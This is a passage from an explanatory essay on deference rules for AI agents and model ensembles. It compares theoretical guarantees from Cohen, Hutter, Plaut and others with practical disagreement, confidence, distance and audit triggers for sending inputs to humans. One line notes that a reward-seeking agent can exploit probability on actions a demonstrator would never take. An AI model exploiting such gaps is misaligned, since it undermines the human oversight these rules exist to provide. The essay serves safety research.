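$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. The list must also be rich enough to contain the twin, which makes the calculation intractable except for very simple sets of hypotheses.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give a rule closer to disagreement in an ensemble. Their agent imitates a demonstrator and has weighted hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading hypotheses gives it, and defers with whatever probability is left:

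$$P(\text{defer})=1-\sum_a\min_{\pi}\pi(a).$$

If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives 0.4 and 0.6, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.3, and defers with probability 0.3. Because the agent uses the minimum, a single leading hypothesis can block an action by giving it zero probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that an average is less safe because it can leave some probability on actions that the demonstrator would never take, which a reward-seeking agent can exploit.

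In a small simulation with about half a million hypotheses, the imitator needed the demonstrator on about 490 of 32,768 steps. The proofs assume that the demonstrator's true policy is among the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in many settings and one of the main weaknesses of their results.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent with a simpler rule for deferring. The agent considers rewards as low as −L possible, although the rewards it actually receives lie between 0 and 1. It defers whenever the expected value of its best plan is −1 or less, and also at random moments that become rarer over time. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to make it defer. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove how fast the agent catches up with its best mentor, which the 2020 paper did not. But the agent is not computable,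 and the true world must still be among its hypotheses.

### Why five trained networks do not inherit the guarantee

Premise 1, that members agree on familiar inputs, carries over best from Cohen and Hutter's theory to deep ensembles. In the theory, the leading hypotheses come to agree with the truth about the results of the agent's own behaviour. Networks trained on the same plentiful labels also come to agree with each other. However, the agent reweights its hypotheses after every observation, while an ensemble learns from a person's answers only if an engineer retrains it.

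For premise 2, the theory relies on a list of hypotheses long enough that some hypothesis predicts disaster for any new event the agent might cause, provided the event is simple enough for the agent's models to recognize. An ensemble of five networks contains only five draws from what one training recipe tends to produce. In the two-feature example, when the starting weights were small, almost no member gave the right answer on the conflicting input. Randomized priors add variety, but they don't guarantee that even one of five random functions will produce the disagreement needed.

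The gap is widest at premise 3. If a set of hypotheses includes the truth and they all agree, they must be right. The equivalent condition for an ensemble is that, for every input, at least one member is right. In the worked example, this holds for only 41% of the hard inputs, and those are the ones the rule flags.

Even when one member is right, premise 4 can fail because of how the rule combines the predictions. A single leading hypothesis can stop Cohen and Hutter's agent because it plans for the worst case, but most deference rules compare an average measure of disagreement with a threshold. If one member of five votes yes (1) and the others vote no (0), the variance of the votes is 0.16, so a rule with a threshold of 0.2 would ignore that member even if it is the only one that is right. The theorems also relate β to the weight of the true hypothesis, and an engineer who sets a threshold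 on familiar data has no comparable quantity to use.

### Whether an imperfect trigger still helps

A defender of deference rules can reply that they are useful even though they miss some errors. In the worked example, checking 1,275 inputs at random would find about 125 errors, while the disagreement rule finds 400. The rule also lowers the error rate among unreviewed answers from 9.9% to 6.8%. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, three language models were 97.87% accurate on the 47% of questions where they were unanimous and highly confident, compared with 83% for the best vote on all questions. About 94% of the vote's errors were on the other questions, which a deference rule would have sent to people.

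The reply is right about averages, but it is less convincing when the remaining errors all concern the same kind of input. Suppose the 1,000 hard inputs in the example are patients at a new hospital. With the rule in place, the overall figures improve, but 59% of these patients still get a wrong answer that nobody checks.

The benefit also depends on what the rule replaces. In the example, a team that checked a random half of all decisions would find about 495 errors. Checking only disagreements instead would take a quarter of the work but find 400. Sasahara and colleagues warn that people may trust unanimity too much when they treat correlated advisers as independent. A team that stops checking unanimous answers also can no longer discover blind spots.

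### Using the members' own confidence

Members can agree on an answer while each is unsure of it, so a rule can also defer when their confidence is low. McDonnell and colleagues did this for records that both members labelled normal. Their rule flagged 5,590 such records for review, which caught about 395 of the 1,793 remaining underestimates. Based on their count of 448 underestimates among records that both members labelled normal, the rule caught about 88% of them, although they write that it caught them all. In most of the underestimates it missed, both members agreed on a severity level that was above normal but still too low, which this rule does not check.

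Even a single model's confidence can help decide when to defer. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that a language model was wrong on 89 of 1,218 test prompts, and that 64 of those errors were among its 20% least confident answers. But deferring corrects an error only if the model or person that takes over doesn't make the same mistake. A larger model answered only 37 of the 89 prompts correctly, so deferring to it could not have corrected the other 52.

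A second model can improve the ranking if the engineer chooses it well. Kotte (2026), in *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, studied models that label words in text, such as the names of people and places. The first model's labels stay in use, and a second model helps decide which of them a person should check. Kotte compared ways of choosing the second model by how much of the best candidate's benefit each way lost:

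| Choice of second model | Benefit lost |
|---|---|
| Same type of model, new seed | 54% |
| Random candidate | 30% |
| Highest overall labelling score (F1) | 31% |
| Most often right on the first model's known errors | 18% |

The best of these methods needs about 100 labelled errors, which means labelling about 1,000 inputs if the model is wrong 10% of the time. Kotte also found that second models helped about twice as much when they supplied probabilities rather than only their chosen labels, so a rule that just counts votes discards useful information.

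Deferring when confidence is low misses errors that every member makes confidently, which are typical of a misleading shortcut. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) gives the example of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Doctors commonly treat it with chest tubes, so a network can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who don't have one yet. In such groups, a network's confidence can even be higher when it is wrong than when it is right. Deferring more often then removes the right answers first and lowers accuracy on the rest.

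### Measuring distance from known inputs

Distance from the training data can reveal a shared error even when every member is confident. In the two-feature example, the conflicting input (3, −1) is 2 away from the nearest training input, so a rule that defers on inputs more than 1 away would catch it. If the second feature is ten times smaller, the conflicting input (3, −0.1) is only 0.2 away from a training input, and the same rule would miss it.

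Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove a guarantee that uses distance instead of disagreement. Their agent asks a mentor at random times and learns from the answers. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier one on which the mentor chose the action that the agent now proposes. The proof needs an assumption called local generalization: using the mentor's action from a similar input x′ on the current input x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

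$$L\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

for some constant L. The total extra risk compared with the mentor then approaches zero as the number of steps T grows, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks. A later paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the approach to environments where the agent's actions have irreversible effects.

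The 2024 proof also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Without a restriction of this kind, Plaut and colleagues show that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The guarantee becomes expensive when inputs have many features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proven limit on the number of questions with n features is

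$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

Over a million steps, this comes to about 100,000 questions with one feature and 720,000 with ten. A learned measure of similarity could reduce the number of features, but it has to keep every feature that separates safe inputs from dangerous ones.

### Random audits and targeted tests

A random audit can find shared errors of any kind, including those nobody suspected. In the worked example, an engineer who has people label 100 randomly chosen unanimous answers should find about seven errors, and has less than a 0.1% chance of finding none. Rare blind spots require far more checks. If one unanimous answer in 10,000 is wrong, the engineer needs about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding even one error. An audit also finds errors only after the ensemble has processed the inputs, which may be too late if a single mistake is catastrophic.

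If the labelled errors from audits share a visible feature, such as the same hospital or camera, the engineer can defer on all inputs with that feature until the ensemble improves. The labels can also help the engineer choose a second model by Kotte's method. The algorithms of Ebtekar and Cohen, and of Plaut and colleagues, ask the mentor questions at random, so that the agent keeps learning even when its own trigger doesn't prompt a question.

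When engineers suspect a misleading feature, they can test for it before using the ensemble. For the chest-tube shortcut, they would collect labelled scans of patients who have pleural effusion but no tube, and count how often all members miss the condition. If all members miss it in 120 of 200 such scans, the ensemble has a blind spot, even if these patients are too rare to show up in a random audit of 300. This kind of test can find only shortcuts that someone has thought of.

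If the test fails, the engineer also has a reason to fix the ensemble's members before adjusting the deference rule. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found that narrowing the accuracy gap between groups when a classifier answers every input can also narrow the gap when it abstains on some. For the chest-tube shortcut, that could mean adding enough scans without tubes to the training data that the members learn the signs of the disease itself.
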